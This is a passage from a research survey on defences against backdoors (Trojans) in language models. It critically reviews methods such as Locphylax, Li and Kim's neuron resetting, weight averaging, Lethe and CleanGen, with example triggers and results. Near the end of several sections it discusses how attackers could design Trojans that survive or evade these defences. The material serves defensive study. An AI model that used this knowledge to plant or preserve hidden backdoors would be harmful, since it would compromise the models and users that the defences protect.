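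Random directions of the same length, and directions at right angles to the translated one, did about as well, so this result is not good evidence of transfer between families. Within a single model, random directions had almost no effect, while the model's own direction reduced the number by 21 to 51 answers. Syed concludes that the effect across families comes from the target model's sensitivity to disturbance, not from anything specific to the translated direction. The length of the translated vectors may also have contributed, since a large enough push in any direction disrupts a model. The 96% transfer rate for Trojans needs the same kind of control.

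### Converting the adapter

A defender may have a LoRA adapter trained on the source model instead of a steering vector. Even a small change to the base model can make the adapter less effective. *ReLoRA* (2026) attaches adapters trained on Llama-3.1-8B to updated versions of that model and finds that they perform worse than on the original. Several methods try to convert an adapter to fit a new model.

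Xia, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-LoRA*, use no text at all. They use singular value decomposition to find the strongest output directions, U, and input directions, V, of each weight matrix in both models. They then look for matrices that carry the source's directions onto the target's, and write the converted update as

$$\Delta W_t = \tilde{U}\tilde{U}^{\top}\,\Delta W_s\,\tilde{V}\tilde{V}^{\top}$$

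where Ũ and Ṽ are the source's directions after this step. But the columns of the source's U are independent, so some matrix always carries them exactly onto the target's, and Ũ is then just the target's own U. The same goes for Ṽ. The formula therefore keeps the part of the source's update that lies along the target's strongest directions, as though the 50th neuron did the same job in both models. It also cannot be computed when the models' matrices differ in size, as they do in the paper's tests, so the program presumably does something more.

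Xia and colleagues converted adapters among Llama, Qwen and Gemma models and tested them on four sets of multiple-choice questions. Converted adapters improved on the base model by an average of 0.85%, against 0.98% for adapters trained directly on the target model. They call this close to direct training, though direct training itself hardly helped. In one case where direct training did help, it raised Llama-3.2-3B from 56.6% to 60.9% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, while the converted adapter reached only 56.7%. Conversion did best with Gemma on a set of science questions, raising accuracy from 71.4% to 75.2%, compared with 73.6% for the trained adapter. They did not test a random adapter as a control.

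Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training*, align activations instead of weights. For each layer, they find matrices T_in and T_out that best align the source's input and output activations with the target's without stretching them. The converted update is then

$$\tau_B = T_{\text{out}}^{\top}\,\tau_A\,T_{\text{in}}$$

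This extends the earlier rule for reordered neurons, PDPᵀ, to models of different widths. Forbidding stretching keeps the fit from exaggerating directions that the texts barely activate. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) found a similar advantage with steering vectors. This type of alignment came within 5.6 points of the target's own vectors on a faithfulness score, while ordinary linear regression did worse and was less consistent.

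The results here are more convincing. In image classifiers, the converted updates raised average accuracy from 59% to 69%, about a third of the gain from fine-tuning the target. Random updates passed through the same alignment raised it by less than half a point. Between two T5 language models, the converted updates raised accuracy on five tasks from 58% to 80% when there was little data to train a classifier on top. However, Rinaldi and colleagues aligned the models on inputs from the task itself, which for a Trojan would be prompts with the trigger.

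*GRAFT* (Dinh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also fits a map between activations and builds it into the half of the adapter that receives a layer's input, but then trains the adapter further on labelled data for the target's task. *Trans-LoRA* (2024) generates artificial examples and uses the adapted source model as a teacher for the target. *Heirloom* (2026) similarly learns from the old model when it moves a phone user's personal adapter to a new base model with different layers and vocabulary.

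| Method | What it uses in place of the original data | Models it connects |
|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues | The two models' weights | Llama, Qwen and Gemma |
| Rinaldi and colleagues | Activations on inputs from the task | Image classifiers; T5 models of different sizes |
| Dinh and colleagues | Activations, then new labelled data | Qwen2.5 and its version for images |
| *Trans-LoRA* | Artificial examples with the source's answers | Different base models |

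None of these methods appears to have been tested on Trojans. Teaching by example would have the same weakness as training on borrowed alignment data. An exact conversion would avoid that problem, but the result would still be a fix for the source model's trigger.

A fix that already works on several Trojans would be a more promising candidate for conversion. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) looks for such a fix by comparing the internal features that three known backdoors use. It keeps the features that occur in at least two of the three and tests them on backdoors not used in the selection. Converting a fix for a single known Trojan would be useful mainly when the models share a source of poison, and even then it would only save the defender from training each model on its own alignment data.

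## Does removing Trojans one has planted also remove an unknown one?

A defender may be able to learn a fix in the target model itself, rather than on another model, by planting a Trojan there and training it away. Huang and colleagues found that this usually also removed the original Trojan in a model that could use tools, and three other groups have reported large effects across a wider range of language models.

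### Overwriting the attacker's response

*Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called Locphylax. (The first author is not the Lin who developed TeleLoRA.) In one of the paper's examples, an attacker has fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and to put "Aha" before the answer when the prompt contains "Current year 2024". If a negative review contains that phrase, the model answers "Aha, negative."

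The defender fine-tunes this model on ordinary reviews and on reviews that contain one of two new phrases, such as "Make life better". This teaches the model to reply "What can I say" to reviews with either phrase. The model then also gives this reply to the attacker's phrase, which the defender never used. Next, the defender trains the model again, pairing reviews that contain the new phrases with the correct answers. After this, the model responds to the attacker's phrase with the plain answer "Negative."

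The new reply does not overwrite the attacker's response every time, so the first round also includes a clustering loss. Let h_i be the final layer's activations on prompt i, I_1 and I_2 the sets of prompts with each of the defender's two triggers, n_1 and n_2 the sizes of those sets, and μ_1 and μ_2 their average activations. The extra loss is

$$L_{\text{cluster}} = \sum_{k=1}^{2}\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i\in I_k}\lVert h_i-\mu_k\rVert^2+\frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i\in I_1}\lVert h_i-\mu_2\rVert^2+\frac{1}{n_2}\sum_{i\in I_2}\lVert h_i-\mu_1\rVert^2$$

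The first sum pulls each prompt towards the average for its own trigger, and the other two pull it towards the average for the other trigger. Suppose each prompt has a single activation, which is 0 for prompts with the first trigger and 4 for prompts with the second. The loss is then 0 + 16 + 16 = 32, and it falls to 0 if all the activations become 2. The formula contains only the defender's triggers, but Lin, Yu and colleagues found that prompts with the attacker's trigger moved to the same region, which they call aggregation.

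The plots of the final layer are weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than they appear. The final layer's activations determine the next token, so prompts that get the same reply must have similar activations there, even if the model produced that reply in different ways. In the middle layers, prompts with different triggers followed varied paths.

A more informative experiment tested attention heads, the parts of a layer that let a token draw on particular earlier tokens. The researchers neutralised one head at a time by making it draw on all earlier tokens about equally. In a model with the trigger "CalatheaOrnata", neutralising a head in layer 5 or 11 initially reduced attack success by 97% on average. After the defender had planted the new Trojans, the reduction was only about 20% in those layers, but between 85% and 96% in layers 4, 6 and 7. The attacker's trigger had apparently started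 to work through different layers. By then the trigger mostly produced the defender's reply, so the researchers presumably counted that reply as a success.

### What Locphylax achieved

The main tests used three triggers: the word "cf", the phrase "Current year 2024" and a passage from *Romeo and Juliet*. The table gives the average ASR over the three, with ordinary fine-tuning on clean examples for comparison.

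| Model | Before repair | After Locphylax | After clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 96% | 6% | 41% |
| Llama-3-8B | 95% | 3% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99% | 4% | 90% |

Locphylax left an average attack success rate (ASR) of 4.41%. Lin, Yu and colleagues claim a lead of 28 to 69 points over other defences, but that range excludes the closest competitor, Fine-mixing, which blends in clean pre-trained weights. Fine-mixing left an ASR of about 19% in the same tests, about 14 points higher than Locphylax. Unlike Fine-mixing, Locphylax does not need clean pre-trained weights.

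The researchers also tested Trojans that attackers had planted by other means. One was a BadEdit attack, which changed the weights directly to make the model misclassify news articles. Two others were in public models that other researchers had trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), rewarding harmful answers when the trigger was present. ASR after the repair was between 0% and 8.25%. These results are stronger evidence than the main ones because the defender had planted its own Trojans by ordinary fine-tuning, a different procedure from the attackers'.

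According to the abstract, clean accuracy and general ability stay within 0.5% of the original model. This holds for drops in clean accuracy, which were at most 0.47 points across the nine combinations of model and trigger, but some gains were larger, up to 2.76 points. Clean accuracy here means accuracy at judging film reviews, the same task that the attacker and defender used for training, so it would not reveal damage to other abilities. The average MMLU score is a better test, and it was 63.65% after the repair, about half a point above the average for the poisoned models.

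### Where fine-tuning stores a Trojan

*Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* (Li and Kim, 2026) also plants Trojans, but only in copies of the suspect model. It uses the copies to find which weights a Trojan depends on, then resets those weights in the original.

They began by undoing parts of an attacker's training in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Each of the model's 32 blocks has an attention part and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's activations separately. The Trojan stopped working when they reversed the attack's changes to all the MLPs, but not when they reversed its changes to all the attention parts. Reversing the changes to fewer than 12 consecutive MLPs was not enough on its own, but four to six blocks sufficed if they also reversed the attention changes in those blocks. The Trojan still worked when they shuffled the MLP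 changes among the blocks.

This seems to conflict with the Locphylax experiment, in which neutralising a single attention head could stop a Trojan. But neutralising a head also destroys whatever it did before the attack, whereas Li and Kim undid only the attacker's changes. An unmodified attention head can still pass information about the trigger to a modified MLP. It is still odd that one experiment found a single point of failure and the other found a lot of redundancy. The two experiments used different models and Trojans, and neither group tried the other's test.

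### Scoring the weights

For each planted Trojan, the defender makes two copies of the suspect model. They fine-tune one on clean instructions, and the other on the same instructions plus versions with a new trigger and response. In the researchers' illustration, "PurpleWolf" produces "You are garbage!" and "RedGhost" produces "You are trash!". The difference between the two copies' weights is

$$\Delta_i = \theta_i^{\text{bd}} - \theta_i^{\text{clean}}$$

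where i is the number of the planted Trojan. Both copies started with the attacker's Trojan, so it largely cancels out in the subtraction. The method therefore learns nothing directly about that Trojan. It relies on the assumption that new Trojans change the same parts of the model that the old one uses.

The defender then scores each component j, which is roughly one neuron in an MLP with its weights. With N planted Trojans, the score is

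$$s_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert\Delta_{i,j}\rVert + \lambda\,\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<l}\max\{0,\ \cos(\Delta_{i,j},\Delta_{l,j})\}$$

The first term is the average size of the changes to the component. The second is their average agreement in direction, measured by cosine, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. Li and Kim set λ to 0.01.

Suppose that the defender has planted two Trojans and each component has two weights. In component A the changes are (0.3, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.3). Both have length 0.5, and their cosine is (0.12 + 0.12)/0.25 = 0.96. In component B the changes are (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6), which have length 0.6 and a cosine of 0. The scores are

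$$s_A = 0.5 + 0.01\times 0.96 = 0.5096, \qquad s_B = 0.6 + 0.01\times 0 = 0.6$$

B ranks higher even though the two Trojans pushed it in unrelated directions. With λ = 0.01, agreement can add at most 0.01 to a score, so it matters only when the changes are very small or two components are nearly tied. The paper defines the score as a sum, but Li and Kim's project page prints it as a product of size and agreement, which would put A first (0.48 against 0). The paper's tests suggest that size matters more than agreement.

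In one of these tests, the attacker's Trojan made Llama-2-7B-Chat refuse harmless requests. Ranking components by size alone reduced ASR from 100% to 10.3%, and the combined score reduced it to 10.7%. Ranking by agreement alone left it at 77.0%. Adding agreement to size slightly raised the average benchmark score, from 58.9% to 59.4%. So the planted Trojans may well share what the researchers call a "signature", but it seems to consist mainly of which neurons change a lot, and much less of the direction they change in.

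Planting several Trojans still helps. On the same task, the ASR after removal was 41% with one planted Trojan and 11% with six, though planting more than five made little difference. With only one, there is no agreement to measure, so most of the gain probably comes from averaging out changes specific to a single trigger or response.

### Resetting the top components

For full models, Li and Kim reset the highest-scoring 3% of MLP neurons in Llama-2 7B, and 8% in Llama-2 13B, to random values. Where the attacker supplied only a LoRA adapter, they set 35% or 40% of its MLP changes to zero. They then fine-tuned the result for five epochs on about 200 clean samples to repair the damage.

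They tested five published attacks with triggers such as "BadMagic", "Discussing OpenAI" and "Current year: 2024". The table gives the averages. The last column gives the results when the defender chose parts of the adapter at random instead of by score, then fine-tuned in the same way.

| Model and trigger behaviour | Before repair | Full-model repair | Adapter repair | Adapter, random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
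| 7B, hostile or biased tone | 28% | 2% | 1% | 6% |
| 13B, hostile or biased tone | 52% | 3% | 3% | 18% |
| 7B, refusing harmless requests | 82% | 7% | 11% | 65% |
| 13B, refusing harmless requests | 88% | 26% | 13% | 83% |

(For the last row, the paper prints a starting average of 84.75%, but its five figures average 87.75%.)

The comparison with random choice is good evidence that the score finds something relevant to the Trojan, at least for refusals. The tone results are weaker evidence, because two of the five attacks worked less than 7% of the time before repair. In the full 13-billion-parameter model, the refusal Trojans still worked on about a quarter of triggered prompts after repair, so the method does not always remove a Trojan completely.

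The adapter results also cover an easier case than the paper's title suggests, because the Trojan is in the adapter and the defender can run the base model without it. If the base model is clean, the defender already has a clean reference and could remove the Trojan by discarding the adapter. The repair is then useful only if the defender wants to keep the other things the adapter taught the model.

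The measured loss of performance on benign tasks depends heavily on the model used for comparison. The next table gives scores for the 7-billion-parameter model with one of the tone Trojans. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and MT-Bench rates conversations out of 10.

| Version of the model | MMLU | GSM8K | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 46.4% | 23.0% | 6.27 |
| Poisoned | 46.7% | 13.6% | 3.52 |
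| Poisoned, then fine-tuned on 200 clean samples | 44.9% | 17.5% | 5.76 |
| Poisoned, then fully repaired | 44.0% | 17.6% | 5.68 |

The repaired model is better at mathematics and conversation than the poisoned one, but clean fine-tuning alone gives almost the same improvement, so resetting neurons did not cause it. The repaired model's mathematics score is nearly a quarter lower than the clean model's, though the attack caused most of that loss. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) describes the same misleading comparison in image classifiers, where a defence can appear to do no damage because the poisoned model started from a low score.

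Li and Kim report similar trends for Mistral-7B and the CodeLlama models. For Mistral they also let the method suppress whole attention heads, so a defender may have to adapt the method to a new type of model.

### Removing one Trojan out of eight

Bouger and colleagues planted eight Trojans at once in each of four Llama and Qwen models, trained the model to ignore one trigger, and tested the other seven. Their procedure doesn't force Trojans together or pick out particular weights. The Trojans came in four pairs: French and German, positive and negative sentiment, upper and lower case, and two fixed sentences, "MY NAME IS BOB" and "MY NAME IS ALICE". The table summarises the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

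| Trojan removed | Effect on the others |
|---|---|
| None (control, ordinary text only) | All eight keep working |
| French or German | Weakens the upper- and lower-case Trojans; both fixed sentences survive |
| Upper or lower case | Suppresses the French Trojan; both fixed sentences survive |
| Positive or negative sentiment | Weakens the French Trojan much less; both fixed sentences survive |
| A fixed sentence | Noticeable effect on some others, but removing "Bob" barely affects French; the two sentences affect each other unequally |

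When removing one Trojan weakened another, removing the second usually weakened the first too. Trojans triggered by a fixed sentence were an exception in all the models. Removing one could weaken other Trojans, but removing any other type left the ASR of the fixed-sentence Trojans close to 100%. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed-sentence Trojan may depend on a broader or more robust mechanism than one triggered by a way of writing, such as French or capitals. Removing it would then disturb components that other Trojans use, but removing those Trojans would not disturb enough of its mechanism to weaken it much.

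A defender could respond by planting several kinds of Trojan, including fixed sentences. The other two methods did remove fixed responses. Locphylax removed "Aha" by planting another fixed reply, and the attacker's insult in Li and Kim's illustration is much like the planted ones. So it may help to plant a Trojan with the same kind of response as the unknown one, but a defender who doesn't know what that response is would have to plant many kinds.

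### Why some removals spread

Bouger and colleagues propose that removing Trojan a also removes Trojan b if both removals change the model in similar ways. To measure this, they run texts that end with b's trigger through the model before and after each removal. For every attention head and MLP c, they record how far its activations moved, giving d_a(c) for the removal of a and d_b(c) for the removal of b itself. The Cross Activation Shift Distance is

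$$\text{CASD}_{a,b} = \sum_c \lvert d_a(c) - d_b(c)\rvert$$

Suppose a model has three components, and removing b changes their activations by 0.5, 0.2 and 0. A removal that changes them by 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 is at a distance of 0.2 from the removal of b, and one that changes them by 0, 0.1 and 0.6 is at a distance of 1.2. According to the hypothesis, the first removal is more likely to eliminate b.

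The distance closely tracked the surviving ASR, with a rank correlation between 0.88 and 0.95 for the Llama and Qwen models (1 means both quantities give the same ordering). The relationship looked like a threshold, with ASR staying high as the distance shrank and then dropping sharply.

This supports the hypothesis less than the correlations suggest. When a removal happens to disable b, the model continues the text normally after b's trigger, as it does after b's own removal, so many of its activations will be similar too. A small distance may therefore result from the Trojan's disappearance rather than cause it. The measure also ignores the direction in which activations move, so two removals could push a component in opposite directions and count as identical. Bouger and colleagues call the measure a proxy that does not show the repaired models are equivalent.

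A defender can't use it to check a repair, since calculating it requires b's trigger. A more useful test would use the distances between Trojans the defender has planted to predict which kinds of unknown Trojan will be removed along with them.

### A Trojan from an earlier stage of training

In the Llama and Qwen models, the Trojan that the researchers removed and the ones that disappeared with it were all planted during the same 50 training steps. A real defender would start after the attacker had finished. The closest test of this situation used two Gaperon models, whose developers had planted French and German Trojans during pretraining. Bouger and colleagues then added the other six in a later phase of training.

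In the larger Gaperon model, removing either language Trojan removed the other. Removing the lower-case Trojan that the researchers had planted also reduced the ASR of both language Trojans, which they had not planted. This result is the closest in the study to the defence they propose. The correlation between distance and ASR was lower here, at about 0.7, and the text gives no exact ASR for the surviving Trojans.

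The removals cost little in themselves. In Qwen3-8B, the MMLU score was 70.0% after planting and between 69.5% and 69.8% after the various removals. But it had been 74.7% before planting. The control model, which had further training on ordinary text instead of a removal, scored 69.9%, and Bouger and colleagues attribute the initial drop to continued pretraining on web text rather than to the Trojans. A defender who plants Trojans this way in a finished model would still have to pay that cost. In Llama-3.1-8B it was only about one point. (For Llama-3.2-1B, the base model's scores are identical to those of a Qwen model, probably by mistake, so the cost there is unclear.)

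It also takes far more text than the other methods. Planting used about 210 million tokens and each removal used about 84 million. Li and Kim, by comparison, fine-tuned a dozen copies of the model and then made their final repair with 200 samples.

### Do the planted Trojans have to resemble the unknown one?

All three methods need some clean text and must train the target model or its adapter, but none needs the attacker's trigger or a clean base model.

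| Work | What the defender uses | How the unknown Trojans compared with the planted ones |
|---|---|---|
| Lin, Yu and colleagues | The target's weights and activations; clean examples of the task | Other phrases and responses; made by fine-tuning, RLHF or direct editing |
| Li and Kim | The target's weights or its adapter; clean instructions | Other phrases and responses; made by similar fine-tuning |
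| Bouger and colleagues | The target's weights; a large amount of web text | Other words and behaviours; made in the same training run, except in Gaperon |

Nearly all the triggers were pieces of text that did not belong in the prompt, so the repaired models may simply have learned to ignore stray text. Bouger and colleagues raise this concern, since all their triggers consisted of three uncommon words. It is a serious possibility for Locphylax, which first teaches the model to give a set reply to out-of-place phrases and then teaches it to disregard them. Testing a clean model with random phrases after the first round would help settle this, but Lin, Yu and colleagues report no such test.

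Two results suggest that ignoring stray text is not the whole explanation. The fixed-sentence Trojans had the same kind of three-word trigger as the others, yet they survived the removal of every other type. A model that had learned to ignore odd groups of words should have ignored their triggers too. Li and Kim never train the model they repair on triggered prompts, so it has no chance to learn such a rule. To the extent that their method works, it does so by resetting neurons that other Trojans also change. Together, the studies make it likely that Trojans planted in one model often share some of the mechanism that produces the response.

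There is much less evidence about triggers of a different kind. In the only direct test, Bouger and colleagues replaced the positive-sentiment Trojan's three trigger words with ten owl emojis. Removing the French Trojan then had little effect on the emoji one, though removing the emoji one noticeably weakened the French one. They attribute the small effect to the choice of Trojans, because the sentiment and French Trojans had little influence on each other with ordinary triggers either. A trigger such as a writing style, a topic or the length of the prompt would be a harder test.

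### What carries over to another model

These studies do not transfer fixes from one model to another. The defender plants and removes Trojans in the target itself, or in copies of it, so the order of its neurons doesn't matter. For other models, they can still reuse the planted triggers, the training settings and the number of neurons to reset. Planting and removing Trojans for each model takes more computing time than TeleLoRA's forward passes, but the defender doesn't have to guess what a Trojan looks like in an unfamiliar network.

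*Plato's Form* comes closer to a portable fix because it builds its backdoor prototype once and then applies it to each model that users submit. It finds the layers whose weight changes match the prototype and suppresses only the matching part, with an adjustable strength. It reports that clean models keep their performance because their weight changes have little in common with the prototype. Matching weight changes directly presumably requires models with the same shape and neuron order, so the prototype should carry over between fine-tunes of one base model but not to a new architecture.

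### Attackers who know the defence

In a test that Lin, Yu and colleagues call adaptive, the attacker trained the model to refuse first and then give the harmful answer, in case the defence affected only the first few words. Locphylax reduced ASR from 96% to 0% on Mistral and from 100% to 0% on Qwen. The test apparently used only 26 prompts, so the true rate could still be as high as about 11%. The attacker also only moved the harmful answer later in the output and did not try to prevent aggregation. The researchers state a different limitation, that they tested only text models.

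All five attacks that Li and Kim used predate their defence, so none was designed to get around it. *Plato's Form* does include adaptive attacks, and it reports a better balance of removal and performance than six other defences.

Bouger and colleagues warn that an attacker could use their findings to design a Trojan whose removal requires unusual changes to the model, so that removing common Trojans would not affect it. They did not test this, but their fixed sentences accidentally came close to being such a Trojan. An attacker could find one without understanding why it survives, by planting several kinds in their own copy of a model, running the published defence on it, and releasing a model with the kind that still worked.

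## How far do defences get that borrow no learned fix?

A defender can repair a model without learning anything from other Trojans by averaging its weights with those of other models, checking its answers against a second model, fine-tuning it on ordinary text with an added penalty, or searching for the trigger and then training the Trojan away. Several of these defences have left an attack success rate below 10%, while TeleLoRA left 59% in the TrojAI contest, though these results come from different models and attacks. A transferred fix is worth learning only if it works better than these defences or needs fewer resources.

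### Averaging models with different Trojans

Suppose that three attackers have each fine-tuned the same base model to answer reading questions and have each planted a Trojan with a trigger of their own. On the question about the Øresund Bridge, all three copies give the plain answer a score of 4. Each copy gives the advertisement a score of 6 if its own trigger is present and 0 otherwise. A defender averages the three sets of weights. If the scores change in proportion to the weights, the first attacker's trigger now produces

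$$\text{advertisement: } \frac{6+0+0}{3}=2,\qquad \text{plain answer: } \frac{4+4+4}{3}=4$$

and the plain answer wins. Averaging preserves the ability to answer questions because all three copies learned it, whereas only one copy learned each Trojan.

If all three copies have the same Trojan, the advertisement still scores 6 and the attack works as before. If two of them share it, the advertisement ties with the answer at 4. A Trojan that only one copy has can also work if it is strong enough, since a score of 15 would average to 5, above the answer's 4.

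The proportionality is approximate and holds only for models whose weights are close together, such as fine-tunes of the same base model. Averaging two networks whose neurons are in different orders would ruin both.

Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, tested averaging mainly on BERT, an older and much smaller language model. They fine-tuned it to classify film reviews and made five poisoned versions with different kinds of trigger. The table gives the ASR for each trigger. The last column is for a clean model, which also gets some of the altered reviews wrong.

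| Trigger | No defence | Averaged with one clean model | Average of all five poisoned models | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100% | 59% | 17% | 9% |
| An inserted sentence | 100% | 35% | 4% | 4% |
| A sentence structure | 96% | 39% | 21% | 17% |
| Chosen synonyms | 98% | 66% | 37% | 22% |
| Words typical of one label | 82% | 58% | 49% | 41% |

Averaging five poisoned models lowered the attack success rate more than averaging a poisoned model with a clean one. But averaging five models divides each Trojan by five, while averaging two only halves it, so this doesn't show that poisoned models are better to average with than clean ones. Adding the clean model to the five lowered the attack success rate a little further, to 23% on average, compared with 18% for the clean model alone. Accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed at about 93%.

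Results on three other datasets varied. On news articles, averaging left 3% of attacks working, close to the clean model's 2%. On a set of offensive tweets it left 51%, but the clean model's rate was 42%. A filter called DAN had a much lower average ASR than averaging on two of the four datasets, although Arora and colleagues claim that averaging consistently outperforms recent alternatives. DAN flags suspicious inputs instead of classifying them, so its ASR can be lower than that of any model that has to give an answer. Unlike averaging, it also needs clean samples for comparison.

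The method allows the other models to be poisoned only if their triggers differ, and the main tests all meet that condition. If the base model was already poisoned, a defender who collects its fine-tunes would be averaging copies of the same Trojan. Merging also failed in *The 'Sure' Trap*, where a malicious adapter kept its backdoor after it was merged with benign ones. An attacker who expects merging can even train models that behave normally on their own and show a Trojan only once merged.

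### The Anti-BAD Challenge

The Anti-BAD Challenge (2026), a public contest in removing Trojans from language models, used weight averaging as its baseline. It had two tasks each in text generation, classification and multilingual classification. According to its *Starter Kit*, entrants received three poisoned models of the same architecture, such as Llama or Qwen, and test inputs without answers for each task. They had no training data, no information about the triggers and no clean model. In the final phase, their code had to finish within 24 hours on a single GPU.

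Entrants in the Anti-BAD Challenge submitted answers to the test inputs rather than repaired models. Some of those inputs contained the triggers, so a program could have searched them for recurring phrases. Programs in the TrojAI contest could not do this. The Anti-BAD Challenge's *Competition Rules* say that solutions in the final phase should emphasise analysis of the models' weights, but entrants still had an advantage over someone who has never seen the trigger.

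The leaderboard's score is the geometric mean of utility, which is performance on clean inputs, and backdoor mitigation. If mitigation is the share of attacks that fail, a model that handles 90% of clean inputs correctly and has an ASR of 20% scores √(0.9 × 0.8), or 85%. The Anti-BAD Challenge's *Tasks and Application Scenarios* gives a different rule, utility minus ASR, which would give the same model 70%. With the geometric mean, a model whose Trojan always works scores zero however well it handles clean inputs, so doing nothing scores far lower than it did in the TrojAI contest.

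The organisers announced the results on 18 February 2026. The overall score is the plain average of the six tasks.

| Entry | Generation | Classification | Multilingual | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIST_ICT (first) | 90.86 and 92.43 | 95.49 and 95.83 | 95.08 and 76.21 | 90.98 |
| UNIST (second) | 91.29 and 92.79 | 87.26 and 87.64 | 95.11 and 68.33 | 87.07 |
| Clean reference | 87.29 and 89.44 | 88.15 and 91.86 | 96.82 and 71.14 | 87.45 |
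| Weight averaging | 91.20 and 92.87 | 75.73 and 75.20 | 89.47 and 62.44 | 81.15 |

Weight averaging was hard to beat on the generation tasks, where the winner scored slightly below the baseline. About two-thirds of the winner's lead over averaging came from the two classification tasks. If the averaged models got between 85% and 100% of the clean inputs right on these tasks, their scores of about 75 imply that between a third and 43% of the attacks still worked. Averaging had scored 90 and 88 on classification in the development phase, which used other poisoned models, so its success can depend heavily on which models the defender has. The copies in the final tasks may have shared a trigger or had stronger Trojans, but the published scores aren't enough to tell.

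No public account of AIST_ICT's winning method has turned up. The rules required the top three teams to submit their code and a detailed report, but the organisers keep the code private.

The winner scored higher than the clean reference, which is a useful comparison but not an upper limit. The reference is one model trained on clean data, and it can make mistakes of both kinds. The BERT results show that many attacks can appear to succeed on a clean model when the trigger makes the text harder to classify. On the offensive tweets, 58% of one kind did. A defence that recognises the trigger and removes it before classifying the text could avoid some of those errors. Entrants also had three models to work with, and combining several fine-tuned models often improves accuracy a little, which may be why even simple averaging beat the reference on both generation tasks.

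### Diluting the Trojan with a newly trained model

Most defenders have one suspect model, not three. The defender in *Lethe* makes the second one. The setting is a customer who sent a public model and some training data to a company for fine-tuning and doesn't trust what came back. The customer fine-tunes the public model again with LoRA, using about 10% of the same data, and merges the result with the suspect model. If θ̃ and θ̂ are the weights of the suspect and the new model, and φ is the angle between them, the merged weights are

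$$\theta_{\text{merge}}=\frac{\sin((1-t)\varphi)}{\sin\varphi}\,\tilde\theta+\frac{\sin(t\varphi)}{\sin\varphi}\,\hat\theta$$

where t sets the new model's share. For two fine-tunes of one base the angle is very small, and the two fractions are then almost exactly 1 − t and t. The formula is in effect a weighted average, so the first half of the method works for the same reason as before.

The second half changes the prompt. A program picks out keywords and adds their definitions from WordNet, a database of English words. For a question about the pros and cons of AI in education, it adds definitions of "AI" and "education". The extra text is supposed to draw the model's attention away from the trigger.

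The researchers tested each half against an attack that needs trigger words in two parts of the prompt, such as "instantly" in the instruction and "frankly" in the message. The models had to name the emotion in a short text.

| Model | ASR before | Merging only | Merging and definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 75% | 4.7% | 3.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 100% | 12.9% | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7B | 100% | 1.8% | 1.2% |

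Most of the benefit comes from merging. The definitions helped noticeably only in Llama-2, and the longer prompt alone doesn't explain that effect, because adding random tokens made almost no difference. The researchers examined 20 cases in which the definitions had failed. The program had chosen uninformative keywords in seven and the wrong sense of a word in five, including one where it defined "get" as a return shot in tennis. The researchers could not explain the other eight.

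With the full method, every reported attack success rate for these three models was below 7% across five attacks on two classification tasks. The method did less well on a chat attack whose trigger is a scenario spread over several turns, such as a conversation that mentions both a bank and a robbery. On DeepSeek-R1, it reduced this attack's success rate from 75% to 16%, while CleanGen reduced it to 11%. On Llama-2, the attack worked 8% of the time on the merged model, but 3.5% of the time after a defence that removes some neurons and then fine-tunes. So the claim that the method consistently outperforms eight other defences is too strong.

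Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually fell by less than three points or rose, though in one chat test it dropped from 93% to 79%. Applying the method to clean models barely changed their accuracy on the emotion task, which stayed between 91% and 93%. This is reassuring because most models a cautious defender repairs will be clean. But the defender has just trained the second model on that task, so the result is weak evidence about abilities the fine-tuning data didn't cover.

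Someone who downloads a stranger's model usually lacks the data it was trained on. To simulate this, the researchers had GPT-5 write 1,600 examples from five samples. With these examples, the attack success rate for Llama-2 was 6.7% instead of 3.1%, and accuracy was 86% instead of 93%. The defender still needs a clean pre-trained model and must know the suspect model's task.

They also tried an attacker who anticipates the merge by training a clean model and subtracting it from the poisoned one. After the defence, this attack worked 15.3% of the time according to the paper's table and 8.6% according to its text. Both are well above 3.1%, so anticipating the merge helped the attacker, but the defence still stopped most attacks.

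### Checking each token against a second model

CleanGen, a defence from 2024, leaves the suspect model's weights alone and keeps a reference model running beside it. For each token y that the suspect model proposes after text x, it compares the two models' probabilities:

$$s=\frac{p_{\text{suspect}}(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{reference}}(y\mid x)}$$

If s is above a threshold, the reference model chooses the token instead. Suppose the threshold is 20. After "July 2000", the Trojaned model gives the first token of its advertisement a probability of 0.99, and the reference model gives it 0.01. The ratio is 99, so the reference model chooses instead and ends the answer. For an ordinary word, the probabilities might be 0.9 and 0.6, a ratio of 1.5, so the suspect model's token is kept. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger or the behaviour.

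The ratio does not distinguish a Trojan from other behaviour learned in fine-tuning. If someone fine-tuned the suspect model on a company's own product names, the reference model would also assign those names a low probability, and CleanGen might replace them.

If the reference model has the same Trojan, both probabilities are 0.99, the ratio is 1 and the advertisement passes. CleanGen's own tests found that a reference with a different Trojan still catches the suspect model's, because it doesn't react to the suspect model's trigger. But the replacement rule can then insert the reference's Trojan into the output. When a prompt contains the reference's trigger, the suspect model gives ending the answer a probability of 0.99, while the reference gives it only 0.01 because its Trojan favours an advertisement. The ratio is again 99, so CleanGen replaces a correct token with the start of the reference's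 advertisement.

*Lethe* tests CleanGen on 12 combinations of models and attacks in chat and programming. CleanGen left an ASR of 9% or less in 10 of them. Its worst result was on GPT2-XL with the scenario attack, where the ASR fell only from 65% to 52%. Generating the answers took 10% to 20% longer than with the merged model, a delay that recurs with every answer.

### Penalising sudden changes between layers

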